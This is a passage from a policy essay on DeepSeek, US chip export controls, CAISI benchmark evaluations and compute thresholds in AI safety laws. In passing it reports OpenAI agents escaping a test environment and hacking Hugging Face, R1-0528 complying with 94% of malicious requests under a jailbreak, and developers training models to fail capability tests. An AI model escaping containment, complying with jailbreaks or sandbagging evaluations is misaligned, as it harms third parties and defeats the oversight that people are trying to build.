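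How much Huawei gains from better software depends on how many chips it can make. According to The Decoder, SemiAnalysis projected in 2025 that China's leading memory maker, CXMT, would produce enough high-bandwidth memory in 2026 for only 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. The production line that Allen examined could in theory have supplied the dies for more than that in a single month. The United States restricted exports of this memory in December 2024, so the shortage supports the case for tight controls, at least on components that China can't yet make in quantity.

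### How far behind DeepSeek is

The US government has tested DeepSeek's models twice, through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls. In September 2025 CAISI compared R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with four American models on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat V3.1, DeepSeek's best, on almost every benchmark, and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity. One American model also cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance, even though DeepSeek is known for low prices.

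CAISI also found that R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. Lutnick said the report showed "DeepSeek trailing far behind", but the report did not express the gap in months. It found that downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown nearly tenfold or more since January.

The second evaluation, CAISI (2026), covered V4 Pro and did put a number on the gap, about eight months. CAISI adapted a method from educational testing in which the models are the students and the benchmark tasks are the exam questions. The chance that model *i* solves task *j* is

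p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)),

where θ is the model's ability and δ the task's difficulty. Fitting this equation to all the results gives each model a rating, on a scale where 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and V4 Pro scored 800. The 460 points between GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro multiply the odds by about 12.5, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks on which V4 Pro has an even chance.

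The size of the lead varied greatly from test to test.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | V4 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 100% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software engineering) | 81% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78% | 44% |
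| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 32% |

V4 Pro came close on well-known public tests but did much worse on PortBench and the puzzles, whose questions are not public. By DeepSeek's own results, the model matched American ones that were about two months old, while CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. A model trained on material resembling public questions, deliberately or not, will score better on those tests than on others. CAISI also committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, which gave it less freedom to pick tests that suited its department. DeepSeek had recovered on price, with V4 Pro cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks.

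Measurements from late 2026 disagree in much the same way. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, released in September, scored 81.1 on the LiveBench tests, against 83.4 for Anthropic's best model. Bloomberg's research arm concluded that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had shrunk from 15% early in the year to 3%, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026). But only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. Two models can also score within 3% of each other and still differ greatly in ability if most of the questions are easy for both.

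Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, rebuilt its index in October so that private questions or hidden answers made up 60% of the weight. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026) reports that the best open-weight model was 12 points behind the leader on the new version, compared with 3 on the old one. V4.1 Flash scored 32, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5, then in first place, and 36 for Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 5.5. The firm had also given more weight to long practical tasks, so public questions leaking into training data can't account for the whole change.

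V4.1 Flash did very well on FrontierCode 2.0, a difficult part of the new index in which the people who maintain real software projects judge whether they would accept a model's changes. It scored 28%, above Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 25.7%. It has only 16 billion active parameters, fewer than half as many as V3, according to Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (max)*. Part of its distance from the frontier may therefore come from making the model cheap to run. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026) reported that DeepSeek charges twice as much at busy hours as at quiet ones. That pricing would make sense for a company short of chips, but also for one that only wanted to keep its machines busy at night.

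The best comparison over time is between CAISI's estimate that V4 was eight months behind and Amodei's January 2025 estimate that V3 was at least seven to ten months behind. The estimates use different methods, and Amodei's was partly a judgment about a competitor. Taken at face value, they suggest that DeepSeek neither caught up nor fell much further behind between the end of 2024 and April 2026. Liang's reported estimate of 12 to 18 months implies a longer lag, while LiveBench results suggest a shorter one.

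A steady lag fits neither side's argument well. Critics who say the gap has nearly closed have to rely mostly on public tests. Supporters predicted a growing American lead, but CAISI's result for April 2026 gives no sign of one over DeepSeek. Supporters can point out that Blackwell chips probably helped DeepSeek build V4, so their prediction has not been fairly tested.

The controls also seem to have given the United States a smaller lead over DeepSeek than the company's shortage of chips alone would imply. According to the minutes of Liang's meeting, DeepSeek had about a twentieth of the leading American companies' computing power, which would imply a lag of 20 to 26 months rather than eight. The computing figure is unconfirmed, and rented chips, distillation and good engineering could all have shortened the lag.

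V5 could help decide between the two readings better than any model so far. If DeepSeek pre-trains it on Ascend chips and it is only about eight months behind the American frontier on private tests, it will be hard to argue that denying China Nvidia's chips still holds back its best developers. A gap of a year and a half would suggest that access to American hardware had been keeping DeepSeek close to the frontier. The new limits on renting chips make such a test more likely, if officials enforce them.

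## Whether training compute still identifies risky models

DeepSeek-V3's training compute, about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, was a third of the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and a thirtieth of the 10^26 threshold in the executive order that Trump revoked. Turning V3 into R1 took only about 5% as many chip-hours as training V3. A developer could therefore build a model that matched OpenAI's o1 and stay well below both thresholds.

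Compute thresholds had critics before DeepSeek's 2025 models. In 2024 the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that the thresholds might quickly become obsolete, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), which defended them. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a paper on regulating AI models after training, calls the idea that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier".

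V3 shows that a capable model can fall below a compute threshold, but this matters to a safety law only if the model is also dangerous. Amodei had tested DeepSeek's model for help with biological weapons, and he did not think the models of that time were truly dangerous in this way. If he was right, a law that did not cover V3 in January 2025 would have done no harm. The worry is that a truly dangerous ability will one day appear in a very large model, and that other developers will soon reproduce it in models small enough to escape the law.

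### How long a threshold lasts

Suppose an ability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, and the compute needed for it then halves every eight months. Reaching V3's training compute takes a thirtyfold reduction, or 4.9 halvings, so a developer could match the ability with that much compute about 39 months later. If the compute needed instead fell sixfold each year, the rate Ho and colleagues measured, the wait would be about 23 months (log 30 ÷ log 6 = 1.9 years).

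Some estimates are much higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that, for models from 2023 to 2025, the compute needed to match an existing ability fell 16- to 60-fold a year, counting improvements made after pre-training.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | From 10^26 FLOP to V3's amount | From 10^25 FLOP to V3's amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
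| 2.8-fold (halving every eight months) | 39 months | 13 months |
| 6-fold | 23 months | 7 months |
| 16-fold | 15 months | 5 months |
| 60-fold | 10 months | 3 months |

The fastest rates are doubtful. A comment on the LessWrong version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objects that some models in the data, such as Grok 3, made up for poor methods with huge amounts of compute. The next model to reach the same level then looks like a great advance in efficiency, though much of the gain comes from removing waste. The commenter expects that excluding such models would bring the results close to the older estimates, and suggests separate figures for catching up with Grok or Llama and for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini. The right rate for a threshold depends on who reaches the dangerous ability first. If it is one of the more efficient developers, the slower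 rows are the better guide.

Even the rates in those rows are hard for a legislature to keep up with. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models began to apply a year later. If the compute needed for a given ability fell sixfold a year, an ability that took 10^25 FLOP when the Act entered into force took only 1.7 × 10^24 when those rules began to apply, about half of what V3 used.

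### Efficiency, distillation and inference

Better training methods are in principle the easiest of these problems to fix, because lawmakers can lower the threshold as methods improve. To keep up with a sixfold yearly gain, a threshold of 10^26 operations would have to fall to 2.8 × 10^24 after two years, just low enough to cover V3, and to 7.7 × 10^22 after four. At the price DeepSeek paid per operation, a training run of that last size would cost about $125,000, which many university laboratories could afford. A threshold lowered to track a fixed level of ability would therefore eventually cover many small developers.

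Distillation is harder to deal with, because most of the computing took place in someone else's model. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens of R1's answers takes 6 × 8 billion × 4 billion, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/500,000 of the American threshold. Even if a law also counts the compute used to train the small model before distillation, the total can fall well below the European threshold. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models DeepSeek used, that earlier training adds about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, which brings the total to about a fourteenth of the threshold. A threshold low enough to cover such a model would also cover ordinary small models made without distillation.

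Heim and Koessler argued that compute thresholds would be hard to evade, because a company that trains with less compute generally gets a weaker model. They treated efficiency gains as gradual progress, not evasion. Distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of another "teacher" model, weakens this argument because a company can cut its own compute several-fold and lose little in the abilities it cares about. Asking how the developer made the model and counting the teacher's compute too is a better remedy than lowering the threshold. But distillation is harder to check than compute, which a regulator can estimate from a model's size and training data. Outsiders still can't settle how much DeepSeek learned from OpenAI's outputs.

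Extra compute at inference is a different problem again, because it can raise a model's performance after training is over. A user can let a model reason for longer, or have it try a problem many times and keep the best attempt. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb for converting this into training compute:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference.

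Using 10,000 times the normal amount of inference, an increase of four orders of magnitude, is equivalent to increasing training compute by 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 orders of magnitude. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP would then perform about as well as one trained with 10^27. By the same rule, V3 would need about five times its normal inference to match a 10^25 model, and about 130 times to match a 10^26 model. If a reasoning model writes 10,000 tokens where an ordinary chatbot writes 500, it uses twenty times as much inference. A model of V3's size would then perform like one trained with 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold.

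Ord treats the formula as approximate. Extra inference helps most with work that has checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, and many techniques reach a point where more computing no longer helps. V3 could not have made good use of 130 times more inference without the training that turned it into R1. Extra inference also makes each answer cost more, so few people could use such a model heavily. This is only limited reassurance, because someone planning a cyberattack may need only a few very good answers.

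Lowering the threshold doesn't fully solve this problem, because developers don't control how much inference other people use, especially with open-weight models. Ord explains that thresholds separate dangerous models from harmless ones, but extra inference makes the danger depend on how someone uses the model. As a partial fix, he suggests keeping the 10^26 threshold for all models and adding a lower one, such as 10^24, for models whose later training lets them benefit from long reasoning. The lower threshold would have covered R1 but not V3. Ord admits that it makes the rule more complicated and less clear-cut. The rule would also have become much broader within a year or two, as most leading developers trained their models to reason at length.

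### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, made the main defense of thresholds in 2024, before V3 was released. They called training compute "an imperfect proxy for risk" but thought it was the best available way to choose which models deserve a closer look. A developer can calculate it easily and estimate it before training starts, and a cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the model. Compute also tracks cost, so a high threshold exempts small companies.

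In their scheme, a developer whose model crosses the compute threshold has to tell the government and test the model for dangerous abilities. The test results determine what safeguards the model needs. Lawmakers may require some precautions for every model above the threshold, but they should let a developer drop any that turn out to be unnecessary. Most other AI rules, such as those on hiring or medical devices, should not depend on compute. A threshold used this way can miss a risky model, as any filter can, and should be judged by whether it picks out the models that regulators most need to see.

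Defenders of compute thresholds say training compute still identifies risky models because the developers with the most compute use better methods to build stronger models, an argument Amodei also made for chip controls. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* likewise treats an innovation as shifting the whole curve relating compute to ability. When methods become six times as efficient in a year, a company that uses 10^26 FLOP gets a model that would have taken 6 × 10^26 FLOP a year earlier. Smaller developers reach the previous year's abilities while the largest developers reach new ones. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defended thresholds on similar grounds after DeepSeek's releases.

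The largest developers may even gain the most from algorithmic innovations. Davidson (2026) notes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many innovations work better in bigger training runs. In his hypothetical example, a mixture-of-experts design saves only about a tenth of the compute at 10^20 FLOP but makes a 10^25 FLOP run four times as efficient. Where innovations do work better at scale, the newest abilities should keep appearing first in large runs.

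R1 fits this account fairly well. A government that had examined o1 when OpenAI first showed it would have known what such a model could do about four months before anyone could download one. The American threshold probably would not have prompted that examination, because o1 was, on Epoch AI's speculative estimate, above the European threshold but below the American one. Missing the leading model of the day is a worse failure than missing V3, but it is more an argument for lowering the threshold than for giving up on compute as a measure.

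Even with an early warning, officials would still have had to work out what to do once an open-weight model caught up. OpenAI can change o1's safeguards or withdraw the model, but nobody can recall R1's published weights. If an ability is dangerous enough, the government has to prepare for when models far below the threshold have it.

### Anthropic's disclosure

All of this assumes that the newest abilities come from training runs above the compute threshold. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 operations. Some of these models had advanced the frontier. Kaplan added that many used considerably less, and that public estimates had typically been too high. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN,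 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, an Anthropic employee then confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

This weakens the case for a threshold of 10^26 more than V3 did. DeepSeek was reproducing abilities that an American company had already shown, and defenders of thresholds expect that to happen below the threshold. Anthropic's models, however, were among the best in the world when they came out. A threshold meant to catch the newest models fails if leading developers can produce them without crossing it, and better methods can't improve models above the threshold if few companies train any that large.

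Kaplan thought better algorithms had contributed most to the recent growth in abilities, but he still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. His word "most" also allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same LessWrong discussion, guessed that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, did exceed 10^26 FLOP. He reasoned that if Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 and methods had since become three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26. These are an outsider's guesses, but if they are right, a 10^26 threshold still covers the most powerful models and misses the tier just below.

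That would make a practical difference in California. SB 53 covers a company once it has trained one model above the compute threshold, but the company must report on a new release only if that model is itself above the threshold. Anthropic could then release most of its 2026 models without having to report on them, though it may publish the same information anyway.

The figure also matters to a dispute about a federal bill drafted by Anthropic, which would treat models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. In October 2026 David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, wrote that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold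 Could Raise Costs*, he added on November 30 that leading models used around 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed cutoff.

Kaplan's article came out four days later. If most Claude models of 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, they used less than ten times the proposed cutoff of 10^25, not a hundred times as Sacks claimed. Anthropic wrote the bill, so it has an interest in showing that 10^25 is a sensible cutoff. But Sacks could be right about the very largest models, and his case about startups is stronger, because at the price DeepSeek paid per operation, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $16 million, and that price keeps falling.

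The number of models above the line has been growing too. By June 2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30 that it believed were above 10^25 FLOP. It expected the number above 10^26 to grow from about ten in 2026 to more than 200 by 2030. These counts rely on outside estimates when companies don't disclose their compute. If the estimates for other developers are as inflated as Kaplan says they were for Claude, fewer models have crossed either line than Epoch AI thought.

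### How the laws define a covered model

Governments now agree more on what developers should do than on which developers the rules should cover. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that most frameworks protect whistleblowers and many require incident reports, but they differ on how large a model must be for the rules to apply. The table lists the main tests for coverage.

| Law | Which models | Which developers |
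| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Presumption above 10^25 FLOP; the Commission can designate others | Any size |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million of compute, or distilled from such a model at a cost above $5 million | Over $100 million spent on training such models |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | Above 10^26 operations | Over $500 million in revenue |
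| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations | Over $500 million in revenue for most duties |

The first version of New York's bill is the most direct attempt to deal with distillation, but it would not have covered DeepSeek. It applied to models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million, however little compute the distilling took. V3's final run, at $5.6 million, would only just have met that cost test. The teacher also had to be a frontier model, trained with more than 10^26 operations. V3's suspected teachers were OpenAI's models of 2024 or earlier, and even o1 was probably too small. DeepSeek had also not spent the required $100 million on training frontier models as the bill defined them.

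The amendments replaced that approach with a test similar to California's, which combines compute with revenue. California counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original training run, so a company can't stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages. But counting those later stages would have added only a few percent to R1's compute total.

California's legislators knew that the compute threshold might miss some risky models. In the text of SB 53 published by AGORA, they find that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need more legislation. The law also requires a state agency to recommend updates to its definitions every year from 2027. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, describes which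 companies the law should cover as still one of the main early choices in implementing it.

Under the European test, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its developer can argue that it does not. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its abilities or reach are equivalent to those of models above it, using criteria such as benchmark results and the number of business users. This power seems to fit models like R1. The Commission can also change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, without new legislation.

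Europeans have debated whether to use that power. Heim and Koessler had pointed out reasons to move the threshold in either direction. Better methods are a reason to lower it. Regulators may have reason to raise it if they learn that models of a certain size are fairly harmless, or if it begins to cover companies that can't afford to comply. Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues have proposed a procedure for defining and updating the threshold. In September 2026, Ansari's survey of compute rules still listed the European threshold as 10^25 FLOP and in force. None of the rules he surveyed imposed any duty on inference.

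Lawmakers also had to decide which compute to count. The EU Act's preamble includes the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler thought regulators should count only pre-training, because fine-tuning usually added about 1% and never more than about 14% in the large cases they knew of. R1's 5% is within that range. But they also cited estimates that improvements made after pre-training can help a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Multiplying V3's total by those factors gives 1.7 × 10^25 to 6.6 × 10^25, a range that includes Epoch AI's figure for o1, about 4 × 10^25. Neither way of counting would have shown that R1 performed like a much larger model.

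### What other tests would have caught in January 2025

Several other tests could replace or supplement compute. R1 is a useful trial case because so much is now known about it. The comparison below shows which models each test would have covered if DeepSeek had been an American company and the rule had been in force when R1 came out.

| Test | V3 | R1 | OpenAI's o1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute above 10^26 FLOP | No | No | Probably not |
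| Training compute above 10^25 FLOP | No | No | Probably |
| Above 10^24 FLOP and trained for long reasoning | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reasoning ability at o1's level | No | Yes | Yes |
| Developer revenue above $500 million | Almost certainly not | Almost certainly not | Yes |
| Computing cluster above 10^20 operations a second | Probably not | Probably not | Unknown |

A test of ability is closest to what a safety law is about, but the result depends on which ability officials test. A test of mathematics or programming would have put R1 and o1 in the same group, however much compute each had used, because R1 matched o1 in both. If the threshold had been real help with a biological weapon, Amodei's judgment implies that neither V3 nor R1 would have reached it.

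Officials also can't test a model's abilities until it has been trained, and someone must first choose which of the thousands of models to test. Heim and Koessler therefore wanted ability tests to follow the compute filter, not replace it. A company that knows what a test contains can also train its model to fail, if failing means fewer duties. CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro hints that familiarity with the questions can also raise scores considerably, since the model did much better on public tests than on private ones.

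Anthropic's federal proposal combines the two steps. In addition to setting a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, it would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). A startup that crossed the compute threshold would have to comply with the bill but would have little reason to fear a ban on an ordinary product.

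Tests based on harm also have gaps. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that, according to California officials, the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The law's definition of a reportable incident was too narrow. A lower compute threshold would not have helped, because the law was already meant for developers like OpenAI.

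Revenue is the easiest of these tests to apply, and it doesn't become outdated as algorithms improve. It also addresses Sacks' complaint about startups. A rule based on revenue alone would cover everything Anthropic and OpenAI release, including the Claude models below 10^26 FLOP. But it would have missed DeepSeek, which gave away its app and weights while a hedge fund paid for its research. Any well-funded laboratory can train a powerful model before it earns much revenue.

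Biden's order set its reporting threshold for computing clusters too high to catch a company like that, though the size of a developer's computing stock would seem to be a better guide. The H800s that trained V3 had only about a thirtieth of the threshold capacity. Even the 50,000 chips in SemiAnalysis's estimate would have reached only three-quarters of it if all of them had been H800s in one cluster. A lower threshold would have caught a stock of that size, but also many cloud companies that never train a large model.

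A test based on the number of users would have flagged R1 within days of its release, but by then the weights were public. Such a test is more useful for widely used products, where a moderate fault can hurt many people, than for keeping a dangerous ability from spreading.

The leading American companies have recently discussed a measure that would account for better methods. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pre-training loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any later training. He suggested that companies agree on loss limits and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. A more efficient method lowers the loss even with the same compute, so a developer can't get around the limit by improving its methods. Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own curve, but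 he listed three drawbacks that a complete system would have to make up for.

Reinforcement learning does not change a model's pre-training loss. DeepSeek built R1 and V3 on the same base model, so the two have the same pre-training loss, although R1 scored at o1's level in mathematics and V3 did not. A limit on loss could slow the growth of base models, but officials could not have used it to detect that DeepSeek had just made one far more capable.

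California may move away from thresholds for some duties. On November 18, 2026, the state's experts and agencies recommended that it set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They also wanted power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input. That cap would depend on what a system is doing, so it could apply to a small model as easily as a large one. The baseline standards would have covered an American company like DeepSeek from its founding. They would also cover the startups that the compute and revenue tests now exempt, though the state has not yet said how much it would require of them.

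## Whether one can back chip controls and oppose compute oversight at home

The US government has to decide whether to keep advanced chips out of China and whether to oversee the American developers who use the most of them. People in the DeepSeek debate have given all four possible combinations of answers to these two questions.

| Position | Holder | On chips for China | On oversight at home |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
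| Both | Anthropic, June 2026 | Expand and tighten the controls | Require tests and let the government block a release |
| Controls only | David Sacks, 2025 | Keep the best chips from China | Opposed Biden's order and California's SB 53 |
| Oversight only | Graylin and Rosenwasser, July 2026 | The controls did not produce a lasting lead | Regulate AI at home, as China does |
| Neither | Adam Thierer, February to April 2025 | Trade restrictions can't contain Chinese AI | Override or pause state AI rules |

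### How well the labels fit

Anthropic fits its label best, though it has fit fully only since June 2026. It backed chip controls throughout the debate, but the domestic laws it supported in 2025 mostly required companies to publish and report information. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that the company wanted to avoid rules written before anyone knew what form the risks would take. It had seen with its own voluntary safety policy that a fixed list of requirements can put 95% of the work into things that turn out to matter very little.

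By June 2026 Amodei thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules, because Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities. He now wants a qualified outside body to test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If a model failed, the government could block or reverse its release.

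Graylin and Rosenwasser call this testing in the style of the Food and Drug Administration. But Amodei names the Federal Aviation Administration as his model, and elsewhere in the essay he complains that drug approval takes seven to eight years. He also writes that controls on chips and chipmaking equipment need to be "expanded, tightened, and coordinated" with allies, and he supports the MATCH and AI Overwatch Acts.

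Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which summarizes the company's proposed law, is a little gentler than the essay. Developers would run the tests themselves, and an independent evaluator would publish a review of the results. The 10^25 FLOP threshold would apply only to developers that earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Anthropic would accept a federal law that overrode state laws only if that law was at least as strong as its proposal, and only on the safety matters the law covered.

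Sacks fit "controls only" less and less well over 2025. He began the year by praising the end of Biden's order. In July he still opposed selling China the best and latest chips but dismissed the H20 as "deprecated", according to *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says* (Lowe, 2025). *White House adviser* (Inside Trade, 2025) reports that in September he wrote that Washington should "update its assumptions" about export controls and let American companies sell more chips abroad.

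By December Sacks was defending sales of the H200 to China. In a radio interview, Hugh Hewitt's *David Sacks, President Trump’s Czar On AI* (2025), he called the chip "lagging" and argued that selling it there takes revenue from Huawei and keeps Chinese developers on Nvidia's software. He still wanted to withhold leading-edge chips, so he supported chip controls in a narrow sense. In July 2026 he told Axios that America would win with a "pro-innovation, pro-infrastructure, pro-energy and pro-export vision", a position closer to Thierer's.

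Graylin and Rosenwasser want the United States to keep its models open to the world and "govern them with confidence at home". They accept that export controls could be justified for a model with strong hacking abilities, but they call the chip controls "a cautionary tale, not a template". They don't say which chip rules they would repeal.

Thierer's "neither" also needs a caveat, since he accepted that hardware limits would matter in the short term. He is the most explicit of the four on oversight. In February 2025 he criticized scholars who wanted "sweeping global computational control mechanisms" that would limit the most advanced models in America.

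In January 2025, Ball defended the chip controls and attacked state AI bills in the same article. The bills he objected to dealt mainly with discrimination by automated systems, and he also opposed a ban on releasing open-weight models. Someone can oppose both and still want a single federal rule that makes companies report their largest training runs, so the article isn't enough to make Ball another example of "controls only".

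### The charge of inconsistency

A critic could accuse the "controls only" camp of contradicting itself, with an argument like this:

1. The United States keeps advanced chips from China because large amounts of compute give whoever has them dangerous or decisive abilities.
2. American developers have more compute than anyone else.
3. The United States therefore has at least as much reason to watch its own developers.

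The conclusion follows only if these abilities are a problem no matter who has them, and "dangerous or decisive" covers two different fears. A model that helps any user make a biological weapon is dangerous wherever its developer is based. But if an ability is decisive because it wins wars, people who want America to win want American developers to have it.

Amodei's case for chip controls is mostly about preventing an authoritarian government from gaining a decisive military advantage. In January 2025 he wrote that he didn't see DeepSeek's researchers as adversaries, but objected to the authoritarian government they are "beholden to". In his 2026 essay he compares a war between a country with powerful AI and one three years behind to Second World War Marines fighting medieval swordsmen. Neither passage gives a reason to inspect American AI companies. Someone who backs chip controls only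 because they fear China's military can therefore oppose domestic oversight without contradiction.

Someone who backs chip controls to keep AI capabilities out of China should still want some rules at home, such as a requirement to protect model weights, even if they oppose compute oversight. A spy who copies the weights gets the result of a training run that China may not have had the chips to do. China would still need chips to run the stolen model, but far fewer than it took to develop. Anthropic's framework would require developers to guard their weights against foreign states and to have a way of reporting distillation attacks to the government.

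The reply about who holds the ability doesn't help people who worry that the ability itself is dangerous. Amodei's four risks include users who want to build weapons and models that escape their developers' control, and neither depends on the developer's nationality. He also writes that AI will soon be too powerful to entrust fully to governments or companies. He would therefore be inconsistent if he opposed oversight, as is anyone who cites bioweapons as a reason to deny China chips and then calls the same danger too speculative for an American law.

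Sacks avoids that problem because he doubts the danger in both countries. He told Hugh Hewitt that the comparison with nuclear weapons was "highly overstretched", since AI is mainly a consumer technology, and that machines turning on people was science fiction. He wanted China to stay behind because he thought the technology with the most developers building on it usually wins. If compute mainly brings economic power, the government gains little by testing American models for catastrophic risks.

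That makes his position consistent, but not necessarily right. He acknowledged that the military can also use AI. Within six months, according to Anthropic, Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in every major operating system and browser, which few other consumer products can do.

### Total chips and single training runs

Another reply is that chip controls limit how many chips a country has, while a compute threshold counts the operations in one training run. Someone might reasonably think that the number of chips matters a great deal and the number of operations in a single run hardly at all.

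DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 chips but trained V3 on only 2,048, over about 57 days. FDD (2025), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, contrasted the roughly 2,000 chips used for V3 with the tens of thousands that Western companies used for similar models. V3's training took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP and 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP per chip-hour. At that rate, 50,000 chips could do 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP a day and reach the 10^26 threshold in about 70 days, while 2,048 chips would need 4.7 years.

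The estimate of seventy days is too short because some of the reported chips were H20s. If 30,000 were H20s, and each did about a seventh of the work of an H800, the whole stock would equal roughly 24,500 H800s and the run would take about 144 days. DeepSeek would also have had to connect all the chips well enough for them to work on one model.

A company with that much computing power does not have to use it all on a single training run. The chips that could do 10^26 FLOP in 70 days could instead train 30 models the size of V3 in the same time without crossing either threshold. They could also be used only to answer users' questions for those 70 days. Conversely, a startup that owns no chips can rent enough for a few months to cross a threshold.

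The difference matters most for arguments like Ball's. He holds that a country benefits from AI mainly by running it for millions of people, so he can support limiting China's total supply of chips without believing that anything special happens when a single training run passes 10^26 operations. Amodei's argument depends on both the size of training runs and the total supply of chips, because he thinks the most powerful systems will take millions of chips to build and that a country could then run a vast number of copies.

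This is a good argument against basing a threshold for training runs on the logic of chip controls, but a poor one against domestic oversight in general, because a domestic rule can count chips too. Biden's order required companies to report very large computing clusters as well as very large models. Anyone who cares mainly about total capacity should have supported the cluster requirement, but Sacks welcomed the end of the entire order.

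### Costs at home and other triggers

Someone can also accept every step of the critic's argument and still oppose oversight because testing and reporting rules take time and money from American developers, whereas chip controls are meant to slow China down. Sacks made this case in December 2025. He called SB 53 burdensome in itself and said that startups would face a "morass" if 50 states each required their own reports.

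This reply is a weak objection to SB 53, because the law exempts startups from most of its duties. It would be much stronger against a rule that made every developer wait months for approval. The reply is logically sound in both cases, but it succeeds only if the rule slows developers down enough, so the dispute becomes one about the effects of particular rules rather than about consistency.

The argument also has to include the cost of chip controls to Americans, since Nvidia loses sales and Huawei may gain customers. Sacks counted this cost, which is why he wanted to sell older chips to China. His positions on chips and on domestic rules both moved toward fewer restrictions on American companies, so his record is more consistent than the label "controls only" suggests.

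Anthropic's position has a different weakness, because the company could profit from both chip controls, which hold back its Chinese competitors, and testing rules, which would bind its American ones. Sacks told Axios that "companies seeking regulatory capture" were among the forces behind new controls. The revenue and research-spending thresholds in Anthropic's framework partly address this concern by exempting most startups, but a rule can still favor companies that already have the staff to comply with it. The suspicion is a reason to check Anthropic's evidence carefully, but it doesn't make the two policies incompatible.

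Finally, a supporter of chip controls might want oversight at home but reject compute as the test for whom it covers. Compute thresholds already miss some capable models, and American officials have better options at home than abroad. They can stop a shipment of chips, but they can't make DeepSeek hand over a model for testing or open its accounts. An American company, by contrast, has to answer a lawful demand for test results, revenue figures or security plans. It is therefore sensible to use hardware to limit a foreign rival and direct tests to check a domestic developer.

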